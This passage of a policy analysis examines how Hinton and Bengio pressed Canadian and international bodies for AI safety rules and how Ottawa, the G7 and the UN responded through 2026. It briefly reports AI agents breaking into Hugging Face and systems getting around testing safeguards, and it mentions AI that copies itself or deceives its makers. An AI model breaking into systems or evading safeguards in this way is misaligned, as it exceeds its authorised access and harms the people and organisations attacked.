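Three months later he, Russell and two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, an English country house. The dialogues are private meetings, which diplomats call "track two" because the participants have no authority to negotiate for their governments. After the second, in Beijing in March 2024, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement of red lines, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to make weapons of mass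 destruction, or deceive its makers. A third meeting, in Venice that September, called on countries to prepare together for AI emergencies.

In July 2025, Hinton attended the fourth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai, then spoke at the city's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. He compared people who build advanced AI to someone raising a tiger cub, who must either get rid of it or make sure that it never wants to kill them. He argued that governments won't cooperate on cyberattacks or disinformation because they use these against each other, but that no government wants AI to take over. He therefore proposed an international network of safety institutes to study how to make AI benign. Countries could share that knowledge without revealing how to make AI more capable.

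Hinton pointed out that Washington and Moscow managed something similar over nuclear war. The weak point is his assumption that engineers can separate the two kinds of knowledge. A method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful as a product and as a weapon.

Hinton attended as a private guest, and his visit was useful to his hosts. Premier Li Qiang opened the same conference with a proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation, and China could gain some prestige by inviting a Canadian Nobel laureate. It is much harder to establish whether the dialogues have changed Chinese policy. Some of the Chinese participants are close to officials, and Beijing now talks more openly about loss of control, but it had its own reasons to worry about that.

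### Hinton's conversations with politicians

Hinton's one clear appearance as a formal witness was in Canada. The Senate of Canada (2026) lists him for a committee hearing on 26 February "As an Individual", Parliament's label for people who represent no organisation. Abroad, he usually meets politicians informally. In 2024, for example, he said that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had advised them to consider a universal basic income because AI would take many ordinary jobs.

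In late July 2026 Hinton gave a keynote interview in Chicago to the National Conference of State Legislatures, the yearly gathering of American state lawmakers. Paul Cutler, a Republican from Utah, interviewed him. Hendrix (2026), in *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers*, reports a packed ballroom and some applause when Hinton defended regulation. But Hendrix thought the audience mainly wanted to bring AI into government faster. During the keynote the organisers handed out stuffed toys of Nora, the dog mascot of their new chatbot.

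On 16 September 2026, Hinton came to the Capitol for a closed bipartisan briefing held by Senator Bernie Sanders on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Curi (2026) had reported the plan in *Scoop*. Sanders also invited Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, to speak. He asked nobody from the big AI companies to speak. Hinton told reporters on his way out that perhaps a year remained in which to set limits, according to Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

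A week later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Hinton had signed the call for such a prohibition eleven months earlier, but he probably didn't prompt the bill so much as give Sanders an ally with a Nobel Prize to put in front of sceptical colleagues. Sanders chose the speakers, and The Next Web notes that he had already written to three AI chief executives urging them to stop building. Better evidence of Hinton's influence would be a senator who was undecided before the briefing and then backed the bill, but the briefing was private and there is no transcript to check.

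### Two briefings to the Security Council

In September 2026 Bengio addressed the United Nations Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace, for the second time. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the council, traces the council's formal interest in AI to a meeting held by Britain in July 2023 and another held by the United States in December 2024. Bengio did not brief the council at either meeting. The country that holds the council's monthly presidency has a large say in who speaks, and the experts at the American meeting included the sceptic Yann LeCun.

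Bengio spoke by video at a United Nations Security Council debate on artificial intelligence, convened by South Korea on 24 September 2025. The United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, a machine-made transcript, records him introducing himself as chair of the International AI Safety Report. He said that if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years. He asked for much more safety research, international red lines, and technology to verify agreements between countries that do not trust each other, as inspectors do with nuclear weapons. He also described his own laboratory, LawZero, as an example of the research the world needed. His role there was already public, since Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had listed him before the debate as a Université de Montréal professor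 and LawZero's co-president.

The following year, Bengio became co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, alongside Maria Ressa. Guterres introduced the panel's preliminary report at a United Nations briefing, which both co-chairs joined by video, just before governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so Bengio doesn't represent Canada in this role either.

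France convened the second briefing, on 23 September 2026, and Bengio opened it. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke as well, The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports. This time Bengio could point to real incidents, and he told the council that AI agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He asked governments to agree on several measures:

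- Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and again that it is safe to deploy.
- Governments would license frontier AI as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, and require its developers to carry liability insurance.
- Companies would report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting system.
- International agreements would guarantee that AI is safe by design.

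The insurance requirement went beyond what he had asked of the Senate. It would give insurers, who lose money when things go wrong, a reason to check a developer's safety claims, but it would work badly for the worst disasters because no insurer could pay for them.

Bengio also answered the companies' complaint that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Each company can, but his reply doesn't address the reason they give, that a rival would carry on. His request for international agreements addresses that problem.

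In the council he called the future "uncertain and debated". He was blunter at an invitation-only meeting at UN headquarters in the same period, where he said it was "almost certain" that AI would get through our defences if it kept improving and nobody solved alignment, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a report from The Manila Times. That prediction depends heavily on the condition about alignment, but diplomats who heard both statements could reasonably have wondered how sure he was.

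Canada had no part in convening either briefing. It has not sat on the Security Council since 2000, and it lost its last bid for a seat in 2020. Bengio did not mention Canada in his 2026 briefing, and to show that parents everywhere have the same hopes, he spoke of a mother in Shanghai and a father in Chicago. The Dakota Free Press' *Computer Scientists to Security Council* (2026), a post on a South Dakota political blog, nonetheless calls him "a Canadian computer science expert".

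China responded by calling for shared global governance, while the United States rejected international controls. The Canadian Press reported that President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his country would oppose any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Bengio had first asked American senators for licences three years earlier, and he was now asking for them again in the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

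## What Ottawa did with the advice at home

Canada can pass its own AI laws without American consent. Bengio was advising the federal government before he began to warn it about AI. In November 2023 he asked Ottawa to license powerful AI, almost three years before he asked the Security Council for the same thing. Both he and Hinton have since told Canadian parliamentarians what they want.

### Bengio's seats in Ottawa

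ISED created the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019 to advise ministers on how to build on Canada's strengths in AI, and Bengio was still its co-chair in early 2024. Two of its working groups published reports, one on turning research into businesses and the other on public awareness of AI. Neither report focused on catastrophic risk. Bengio may have raised it in private, but the published advice was what a government anxious about growth would have wanted anyway. On 2 October 2026 he joined the National Council on Artificial Intelligence, whose remit includes safety, but by early December that council was only two months old.

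Hinton has preferred to talk to the public. In February 2026 he told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology that he was "a complete amateur at policy" (*Evidence*, 2026). He thinks politicians hear constantly from technology companies and will resist them only if voters push the other way, as happened with oil companies once people understood climate change.

Bengio's support for a Canadian safety institute is an early case of advice that Ottawa followed, though he was encouraging a minister who was already inclined to agree. The day after Champagne said he was considering an institute, Bengio told Hemmadi, "I think we need that", adding that Canada had the talent to contribute. The 2024 federal budget gave the institute CAD 50 million over five years.

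He got less on licensing. In the same interview he repeated his call for licences, which companies would lose if they misbehaved. Champagne didn't rule this out, but said he would watch whether Canada's allies adopted such a system and that any measure would need international coordination. That was reasonable for a middle-sized country with few leading AI companies. It also meant Ottawa could wait indefinitely, because the US Congress never passed a licensing law.

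### "Better than no law"

Canada had an AI bill at the time, the AI and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It would have placed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. Champagne then proposed amendments that defined the term and added a category for general-purpose AI.

Bengio gave MPs his view of the bill in early 2024. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology* records that he supported it broadly and wanted it passed quickly, because an imperfect law that officials could adapt later was "better than no law". As drafted, he said, it would take about two years before anyone could enforce it. He asked for three changes:

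- Some rules should apply as soon as the bill passed, starting with a registry. Developers of systems above a set level of capability would have to report to the government on their safety and security measures, and a regulator would use the reports to write the requirements for future permits.
- The high-impact category should include threats to national security and society, such as AI that could help to design weapons, deceive people as well as a human can, or copy itself against its instructions.
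- Developers should have to register a system and demonstrate its safety before they had finished training it, and again before release.

With these changes the bill would have led to much the same licensing system that he had described to Hemmadi three months earlier.

Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP from Nova Scotia, thought the bill was already too broad. A company in his riding was training AI to tell a scallop from a surf clam, and he worried that the general-purpose provision would cover such harmless business tools. Bengio replied that general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous if misused, and that stricter oversight of them would encourage companies to build specialised ones, which are safer.

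They also disagreed about whether Parliament could repair a bad law. Perkins said that legislation typically comes back to Parliament only after five to ten years, and that he didn't like giving the department a blank cheque in the meantime. Bengio was relying on that flexibility because he expected officials to update the regulations as AI improved. Another witness, law professor Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal, supported the bill but pointed to a conflict of interest, since the new AI commissioner would be closely tied to ISED, which also funds the industry.

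The committee had not finished with the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ends a session and kills unfinished government bills, so the AI and Data Act failed for reasons that had little to do with the arguments of Bengio or anyone else.

Ottawa deliberately did not bring it back. In October 2025 Bengio and Evan Solomon spoke one after the other at the Attention Forum, a Montreal conference on digital governance. *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Bengio asked for rules requiring developers to disclose what their systems can do, what data the systems were trained on, what risks they pose and how developers manage those risks. He also said that regulators lacked the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, so developers should have to hire independent auditors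 or insurers to assess them.

Solomon came on stage shortly afterwards and repeated that he would introduce privacy legislation but not the previous government's AI law. He described his policy as a middle course between the United States and China, which see any regulation as a constraint, and the European Union, whose model critics call "too stifling on innovation". He said Canadian businesses needed to stay competitive. He had announced this policy in June, promising less emphasis on "warnings and regulation".

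Some people who wanted AI rules also opposed reviving Bill C-27. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told MPs in March 2026 that the bill had always felt like a rushed response to pressure to do something, and that reviving it under a new name would repeat the mistake. It largely copied a European approach that France and others were backing away from. Solomon could therefore have dropped the bill and still followed much of Bengio's advice by writing a shorter and better one. By early December 2026 he had not written one.

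The harm done by the delay is hard to estimate. Bengio estimated that a law passed in 2024 would have been enforceable in about 2026, the year OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A Canadian regulator might have had a safety assessment on file by then, but it is much less likely that it could have stopped an American company's agents from attacking another company's platform.

### What Hinton asked of the Senate

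Hinton appeared before the senators on 26 February 2026, while the new national strategy was still in preparation. He warned of a "longer-term existential threat", but he asked Parliament to legislate on chatbots. He said any chatbot used in Canada should pass strong tests before release, and its maker should have to publish what the tests were and their results. The tests should check, for example, whether a chatbot encourages children to kill themselves and how easily a user can trick it into explaining how to make a bomb. He said that releasing a chatbot without very extensive testing on suicide "ought to be a crime".

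Hinton argued that a middle-sized country should regulate AI because American companies want to sell the same chatbot everywhere. If Canada and Europe, perhaps with South Korea, all insist on tests, the companies may prefer that the United States adopt the rules too, because "they don't want to split the market". Europe's privacy law has had a similar effect on companies elsewhere.

The argument depends heavily on Europe, because Canada alone is a small market that a company can do without. In August 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay news publishers as a Canadian law would have required. Hinton seemed aware of this problem, saying that Canada had to accept it was not one of the two major players and should form alliances with other medium-sized countries, above all in Europe. When asked whether Canada could technically keep out chatbots that had not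 passed its tests, he said he had no idea.

On the danger of AI taking over, Hinton asked only for research. He said that nobody knew how to solve the problem, that perhaps 1% of AI researchers were working on it, and that if they did not solve it before AI surpassed people, "I think we're toast". He named two University of Toronto colleagues, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, as evidence that Canada already led in this field. He was less hopeful about building the most advanced AI in Canada. One of his former students had left the Vector Institute, which could give him 100 specialised chips, to work for Elon Musk, who could give him 100,000.

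He also told the senators, "I don't believe in slowing it down", because AI has so many good uses. That seems to conflict with the call to prohibit superintelligence he had signed four months earlier.

The rest of his advice was about jobs. He expects massive unemployment, beginning with jobs such as call-centre work, and a collapse in tax revenue just as more people need help. He asked Ottawa to fund economic research on taxation and mentioned Bill Gates's proposal to tax AI agents that replace workers. Regulating chatbots, funding safety research and planning for unemployment would have met most of the requests Hinton made that day.

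### What Bengio asked for in 2026

Bengio addressed the same Senate committee on 12 March and the House industry committee on 23 March. The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Evidence* (2026) for his appearance records that he proposed two working templates: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which he had helped to write, and California's SB 53. Both make companies document how they assess and manage risk. He added that a regulator must be able to tell a company, "Oh, wait, this is too dangerous", and make it change course.

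He told MPs that this would be a small burden on companies. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026) records him saying that, under the European code, companies do what they were already doing but also publish the reports and accept that a regulator can intervene. All but one of the American companies had agreed to it. He blamed Canada's and Europe's weakness in AI on investors' fear of risk and a lack of self-confidence. He said he was asking only for transparent risk management and a demonstration that a system will not cause harms that scientists can anticipate.

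Bengio told senators that companies unable to give "strong assurances, scientifically speaking" against misuse and loss of control should not be allowed to release their systems. He also told MPs companies could not mathematically guarantee that their models would behave as intended. To adopt this rule, Parliament would have to decide how strong the assurances must be. A strict standard could keep every current frontier model out of Canada, while a loose one would add little to what the companies already publish.

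In the Senate he also asked for a law setting out companies' liability when their AI causes harm. Insurers had begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies and sell separate cover for it. He thought companies would buy that cover, and behave better, if victims could sue them successfully. Such a law would need no new regulator, but Ottawa couldn't enact all of it alone because most injury lawsuits fall under provincial law.

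Both committees had in mind the recent killings at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. The killer had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. Bengio called the case an example of what happens without corporate accountability and government oversight. Hinton, who spent ten years at Google, was more sympathetic to the company. He guessed that thousands or tens of thousands of other users had profiles just as frightening, so OpenAI would have had to decide which to report.

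MPs from different parties seemed receptive. Michael Guglielmin, a Conservative, complained that Canada had "no AI laws here and no safety watchdog", a very different concern from the one Perkins had raised about surf clams two years earlier. Dominique O'Rourke, a Liberal, asked how Parliament could take its time over legislation and still be ready for mass job losses within five years. Bengio answered that Parliament needed to go faster, and that Canada had moved very quickly on the pandemic and Ukraine. He advised starting with a few like-minded democracies rather than waiting for a global agreement.

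The other experts at the House hearing agreed on less. Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, wanted a single comprehensive AI statute, while Geist wanted to modernise privacy law first. Geist also proposed an AI transparency act that would make companies publish their policies on banning users and contacting the police, disclose which works they used to train their models, and report government demands about users. Bengio wanted different disclosures, but one law could require both. Disclosure probably had the widest support at the hearing of all the scientists' requests.

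### The task force and the consultation

In September 2025, Solomon appointed a 28-member task force, his main source of outside advice on the strategy. Neither Hinton nor Bengio was on the government's list of members, but Sam Ramadori of LawZero, Bengio's laboratory, was.

The absence of the two scientists wasn't necessarily a snub. When a senator asked Hinton whether the government had consulted him on the strategy, he said that it had not really done so but had offered him opportunities, and that he had been "too busy to take them, so that's my fault". He therefore passed up his most direct chance to change the plan.

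The government also held a 30-day public consultation, which drew more than 11,000 submissions. Officials used AI to analyse them and published a summary in February 2026. Geist told MPs that officials deserved credit for releasing the raw responses, but he thought the summary emphasised points that were not the main concerns of either the experts or the public. He called such documents "what we want you to think we heard" reports. If he is right, how officials used the responses was a bigger weakness than who got to speak.

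### What AI for All leaves out

AI for All appeared on 4 June 2026, after all three hearings. In it, ISED names Hinton, Bengio and Sutton as "the three so-called godfathers of AI". The nickname usually refers to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Replacing LeCun with Sutton makes the group Canadian, but Sutton has publicly rejected the other two's warnings. The chapter on computing power and data opens by naming the three again, as evidence that Canada "is where modern AI began".

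The 50-page document does not mention loss of control or superintelligence, and it does not use the words "existential" or "catastrophic". ISED writes of a "profound strategic risk for Canada", by which it means the risk of falling behind other countries.

The idea that AI might endanger humanity appears once, in a paragraph on why Canadians are slow to use AI. There, ISED cites a poll in which half of Canadians "regard AI as a threat to humanity", concludes that low literacy and low trust are holding back adoption, and proposes training as the remedy. Hinton and Bengio, whom ISED celebrates on the same page, also see AI as a threat to humanity, and a lack of knowledge about AI doesn't explain their concern.

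In March Bengio had warned MPs against trying "to establish confidence through marketing", by telling people that their jobs and data would be safe and that no rogue AI would emerge. AI for All doesn't go that far. Solomon's foreword admits real concerns about jobs, privacy, sustainability and sovereignty, and the chapter on protection covers deepfakes, disinformation and biased algorithms. Canadians already experience these harms, and ministers have good reason to deal with them first. But a five-year strategy on a technology that it describes as changing at "staggering speeds" should have included at least a sentence on what Canada would do if the two scientists turned out to be right.

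ISED evidently knew what worried Hinton and Bengio. The strategy's passage on LawZero describes AI that could oversee the agents built by leading companies and help keep "increasingly capable AI" aligned with human interests. The government also promises to work with frontier AI companies against "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". It presents LawZero as a Canadian champion alongside Cohere and says such research could provide world-leading solutions if someone scales it commercially, but it leaves out the warning that led Bengio to start LawZero.

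The strategy's main response to the scientists is CAD 50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks, do technical research and publish evaluations of AI models. This work is useful, and both men have asked for it. But the strategy doesn't require companies to give the institute access to their models, so the institute's evaluations will depend largely on what companies choose to share. The government also plans a certification programme for trustworthy AI products and wider use of watermarks to identify AI-made content.

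The new funding ISED itemises totals roughly CAD 2.4 billion, and the safety institute gets about 2% of it. The government will give the same amount to a programme that helps artists use AI, and ten times as much to help businesses in the regions adopt it. Hinton and Bengio had asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The comparison is rough, since much of the CAD 2.4 billion isn't for research, and it leaves out the money that Ottawa and Germany promised LawZero three months later.

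ISED promises privacy and online safety laws. The Prime Minister's release on the day of the launch says the online safety regime will protect chatbot users as well as people on social media. That comes close to Hinton's concern about suicide but does not meet his demand for tests with published results. It is hard to credit him, since Tumbler Ridge and lawsuits over children's deaths were also pushing ministers to act.

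### Bills and answers since June

Ottawa began to introduce the promised laws at once. In the last two weeks before Parliament's summer break, the government published its AI strategy and introduced two bills, one requiring social media platforms to ban children under 16 and the other on privacy (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). Telecompaper's *Canada plans new legislation to update privacy law for digital economy* calls the privacy bill, C-36, a key part of the strategy.

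Bill C-36 would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). It would also give people rights against automated decisions and allow fines on companies of up to CAD 25 million or 5% of global revenue. Parliament Audit does not expect the bill to take effect until about 2030 (*Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*, 2026). Hinton said in October 2026 that there were perhaps one or two years left to prepare.

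The government also wants a new digital regulator to enforce online safety and privacy rules. The Canadian Press' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work* (2026) reports that the regulator would take over supervising technology companies from the privacy commissioner. In March, Bennett had instead asked for a privacy commissioner with stronger powers and a larger budget.

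Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". The Canadian Press's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026) reports that Solomon replied the next day that such warnings weren't new and that solutions existed. He pointed to Bengio's work on safe AI and to the regulator that the privacy legislation would create, which would have "the power to hold these big companies to account".

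A privacy regulator can punish a company for misusing personal data, but it has no obvious way to stop one from training a model that might escape control, which was Coxon's concern. A regulator with staff, legal powers and experience of large technology companies could take on that job later if Parliament gave it the authority.

A week later, when an interviewer asked him directly about existential risk, Solomon said he took all the risks seriously. According to The Canadian Press, he said he had mentioned the age of the warnings "not to discount the seriousness of it" but to show that Ottawa had already acted, and he called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". But he announced no Canadian rules for frontier AI. That month he had also launched principles for data centres, which companies including Amazon, Google and Anthropic signed, but the federal government will not enforce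 them.

### Each demand and the response

The table compares the scientists' main requests with what the federal government had done by early December 2026. Ottawa may have acted for other reasons, so "done" means only that the action matches the request.

| What they asked for | What Ottawa did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian AI safety institute (Bengio, 2023) | Opened one in November 2024 and promised it CAD 50 million more in AI for All | Done |
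| Much more money for safety research (both, since 2023) | Funded the safety institute and alignment research, and with Germany promised LawZero up to CAD 300 million | Partly done, and the closest match after the institute |
| Quick passage of the AI and Data Act, with some rules in force at once (Bengio, 2024) | Let the bill die in January 2025 and declined to revive it | Refused |
| Licences, and proof of safety before release (both) | Said in 2023 that it would watch what allies did, and introduced no such system | Not done |
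| A registry of the most capable systems (Bengio, 2023 and 2024) | Nothing | Not done |
| Mandatory chatbot tests with published results (Hinton, 2026) | Promised an online safety regime that covers chatbots, and public evaluations by the safety institute | Partly promised |
| Disclosure of how companies manage risk (both) | Issued a voluntary code in 2023, and promised watermarks and a certification programme | Voluntary only |
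| Assessment by independent auditors or insurers (Bengio, 2025) | Nothing | Not done |
| Legal liability for harm caused by AI (both) | Proposed fines for the misuse of personal data in Bill C-36 | Not done |
| Cooperation among middle-sized countries (both, 2026) | Formed a technology alliance with Germany, joined a call for stronger oversight and proposed a technology stability board | Begun, without binding rules |
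| Plans for mass unemployment and lost tax revenue (Hinton, 2026) | Promised training, job placements and better tracking of AI's effect on work, with nothing on taxes | Partly done |
| A prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees (both, 2025) | Did not mention superintelligence in AI for All | Not done |

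## What Canada argued for abroad

When Champagne put off licensing in 2023, he said that any such measure would need international coordination. Canada was in a position to ask for that coordination in 2025, when it held the presidency of the G7, the group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States. The country that holds the presidency proposes the agenda and prepares the first drafts.

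### The G7 at Kananaskis

G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Alberta, from 15 to 17 June 2025. The chair's summary gives stronger economies as the meeting's aim (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). In their statement "AI for Prosperity" (G7, 2025), the leaders committed to speed up the use of AI in public services, help small businesses adopt it, deal with its energy demand, and widen access to it in developing countries. An attached "AI Adoption Roadmap" is meant to take small firms from being "AI-aware" to "AI-powered".

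The leaders acknowledged problems, including strain on electricity grids, job losses in the arts and the exclusion of poorer countries. But the body of the statement has nothing on loss of control, AI-assisted weapons or any other catastrophic risk. The roadmap's section on trust is mainly about reassuring the customers of small firms that use AI. The statement doesn't name Hinton or Bengio, and there is no sign that either man helped prepare it.

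The G7 had previously been bolder on AI safety. At Hiroshima in May 2023 its leaders started a process on safe AI, and in a code of conduct agreed that October they asked developers to watch for biological misuse and for models that copy themselves. *G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion* (2025), a news report from Kananaskis, calls the new text a break with this earlier approach and compares it with an AI summit in Paris that February, which also put adoption first.

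It is hard to know how much of this was Canada's choice. Every member has to accept a G7 text, and the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, had told the Paris summit that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety. A Canadian draft about loss of control would probably have failed, but there is no sign that Canada wrote one. Canada also used its own events to promote adoption, the policy that Solomon was announcing at home that same month. The Canadian Press' *G7 members agree to increase use of artificial intelligence in public sector* (2025) reports that Canada would host "rapid solution labs" on what keeps governments from adopting AI. G7 industry and technology ministers reported in a declaration later that year that the labs had taken place. Canada could have hosted one on testing frontier models for any interested members.

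Three months after the summit, Hinton and Bengio signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Neither the Kananaskis statement nor the two international texts on AI that Canada signed in the autumn of 2026 contain such a prohibition.

### A stability board for technology

Canada's most original proposal came in mid-September 2026, just after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown. Carney told Bloomberg that countries needed to coordinate and that a "technology stability board" like the Financial Stability Board would make sense, according to the Canadian Press.

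The G20, a larger group of major economies that includes China, set up the FSB in 2009 after the banking crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the European Union. They watch for weaknesses that could spread between countries' financial systems, coordinate each country's rules, and check whether members have adopted them. Every year the FSB publishes a list of banks so large and connected that the failure of one could damage the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, while running first the Bank of Canada and then the Bank of England.

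He has said little in public about which parts he would copy. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article, Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) write only that the new body would help to set norms and constraints. A close copy would probably list the companies whose models could cause harm across borders, agree on common tests for those models, and leave each government to enforce the results. Copying the FSB is attractive because no parliament had to ratify its charter, and the United States and China are both members.

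But a close copy of the FSB could not do most of what Bengio wants from an international body. The FSB's charter creates no legal obligations, its members decide by consensus, and it has no inspectors. Its standards work because members already have regulators that can fine a bank or take away its licence. Neither Canada nor the United States has a federal regulator with that power over frontier AI, so a technology stability board could agree on an excellent test that neither country could enforce. Even members with regulators can be slow. American officials missed the January 2023 deadline for the last part of the international rules on bank capital. In 2015, seven years after the crash, the FSB agreed its main rule on how the biggest banks should absorb their own losses, and the rule took full effect only in 2022. Hinton estimates that there is much less time than that to act on AI.

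The design almost certainly comes from Carney's own career and not from Bengio, whose model has been the agency that inspects nuclear sites. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman had also made the comparison with banking, proposing a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the FSB, in Foreign Affairs in 2023.

Financial regulators had warned about AI shortly before Carney did. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, who now holds Carney's former posts as governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". The FSB's concern was cyber security, according to *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 1 September 2026). Carney would have had good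 reason to follow a warning from the body he used to run. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for something similar in June 2026, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* reports.

Bengio may still have had a smaller part in the proposal. His three years of warnings could have made Carney more willing to believe that AI needed a global body at all, and the two may have discussed it privately. Neither man appears to have said that either happened. Carney gave Bengio a seat on his AI council about two weeks after proposing the board.

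### The call by twenty countries

The first text on controlling frontier AI that Carney signed that autumn came from Norway and Finland. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told Zeff and colleagues that he sent Carney a text message asking him to join and that Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." At about the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with French President Emmanuel Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, the French islands off Newfoundland.

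The quick answer shows that Carney was keen, but also that he was joining a plan others had begun. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a Finnish-language press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, attributes the appeal to Støre and the president, Alexander Stubb.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text of a joint statement dated 21 September. The Canadian Press dates the statement to the following day, during the UN General Assembly. It carries the names of 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

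The leaders called on three groups to act:

1. Companies should test models before deployment, as a mandatory step, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that sets standards, makes verification possible and calls governments together when AI crosses set thresholds of capability.

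The third request goes further than Carney's public proposal, since the FSB does not verify anything inside a company. The thresholds resemble the automatic rules that Hinton and Bengio suggested in 2023, but a threshold in the September text would only trigger a meeting, and the word "explore" does not commit anyone to creating the institution. When Finland published the text, Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries whose leaders had signed it. China's leader had not signed either.

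In the speech in which he rejected any global control of AI, President Trump also said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Reporters in Ottawa asked Solomon about this on 23 September, a day after the American president had attacked the whole idea. He said that Canada was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners" for regulation on AI safety and reliability, and that he had met his foreign counterparts after Carney raised the technology stability board with other leaders. When they asked whether Canada was taking a leadership role, he turned to domestic matters. In 2023, speaking about Bengio's new appointment, Champagne had called Canada "front and centre".

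His caution may have been good tactics, because other governments might find it easier to back a board that isn't Canada's project, and Canada had little to gain from provoking Trump. But it is difficult for Canada to build a reputation on a cause if it declines to be seen leading it.

### The Paris Call

Canada signed a second declaration at a meeting in Paris on 9 November. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Canada's Cohere. The copy that the Dutch government posted the next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

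Canada's copy also has four signatories from civil society, and the first is "LawZero (Yoshua Bengio)". Cohere, Aidan Gomez's company, therefore endorsed the same text as Bengio two months after Gomez had dismissed estimates of the chance of extinction as guesswork. Both could sign partly because the declaration asks little new of anyone.

The table sets both texts beside the measures that Bengio put to the Security Council on 23 September.

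| Bengio's proposal | The 20-country statement | The Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before training | Nothing | Standards from national authorities, covering a model's whole life |
| Proof of safety before deployment | Mandatory testing and independent evaluation | Independent evaluation, which developers will support "where appropriate" |
| Licences for frontier AI | Nothing | Nothing |
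| Compulsory liability insurance | Nothing | Agreement that laws should clarify who answers for large-scale damage |
| A common definition of incidents and a shared reporting system | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Agreement that common classification has value |
| International agreements to make AI safe by design | Exploring a new institution | Incentives to put safety first from the design phase, and no new institution |

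The Paris text is better than the September one in some respects. Its signatories name loss of control as a risk, which ISED did not do in AI for All five months earlier. Developers commit to being able to shut models down, including models in training and models they use only internally. Policymakers commit to offering secure channels for whistleblowers, which Hinton and Bengio asked for in 2023. Ottawa could do that alone, so it will be easy to see whether it keeps the promise.

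Most of the rest is weaker. The 20 countries wanted to explore an institution, but the declaration offers only "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French safety group that helped organise the red lines appeal, thinks it lacks teeth.

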